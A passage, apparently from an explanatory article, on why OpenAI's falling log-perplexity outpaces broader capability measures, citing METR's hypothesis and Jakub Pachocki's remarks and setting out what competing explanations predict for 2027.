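Broader measures of ability don't show the same bend. On 5 December METR hypothesized that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

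Forecasters who extend the pretraining curve can measure it but don't know what level they need, and Hans Moravec and Ajeya Cotra had the same difficulty with computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began when the company switched to the model at about 0.76. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 takes more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

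The competing explanations imply different curves for 2027. If log-perplexity has been falling faster because of a backlog of delayed work, its fall should slow again as the backlog runs out. If reasoning models gave a one-time gain, Anthropic's benchmark scores should keep rising at a new but constant rate. If AI is increasingly driving its own improvement, both trends should keep accelerating, unless limits on computing power or experiments slow them. Outsiders can tell which explanation fits only if the companies keep publishing the figures.
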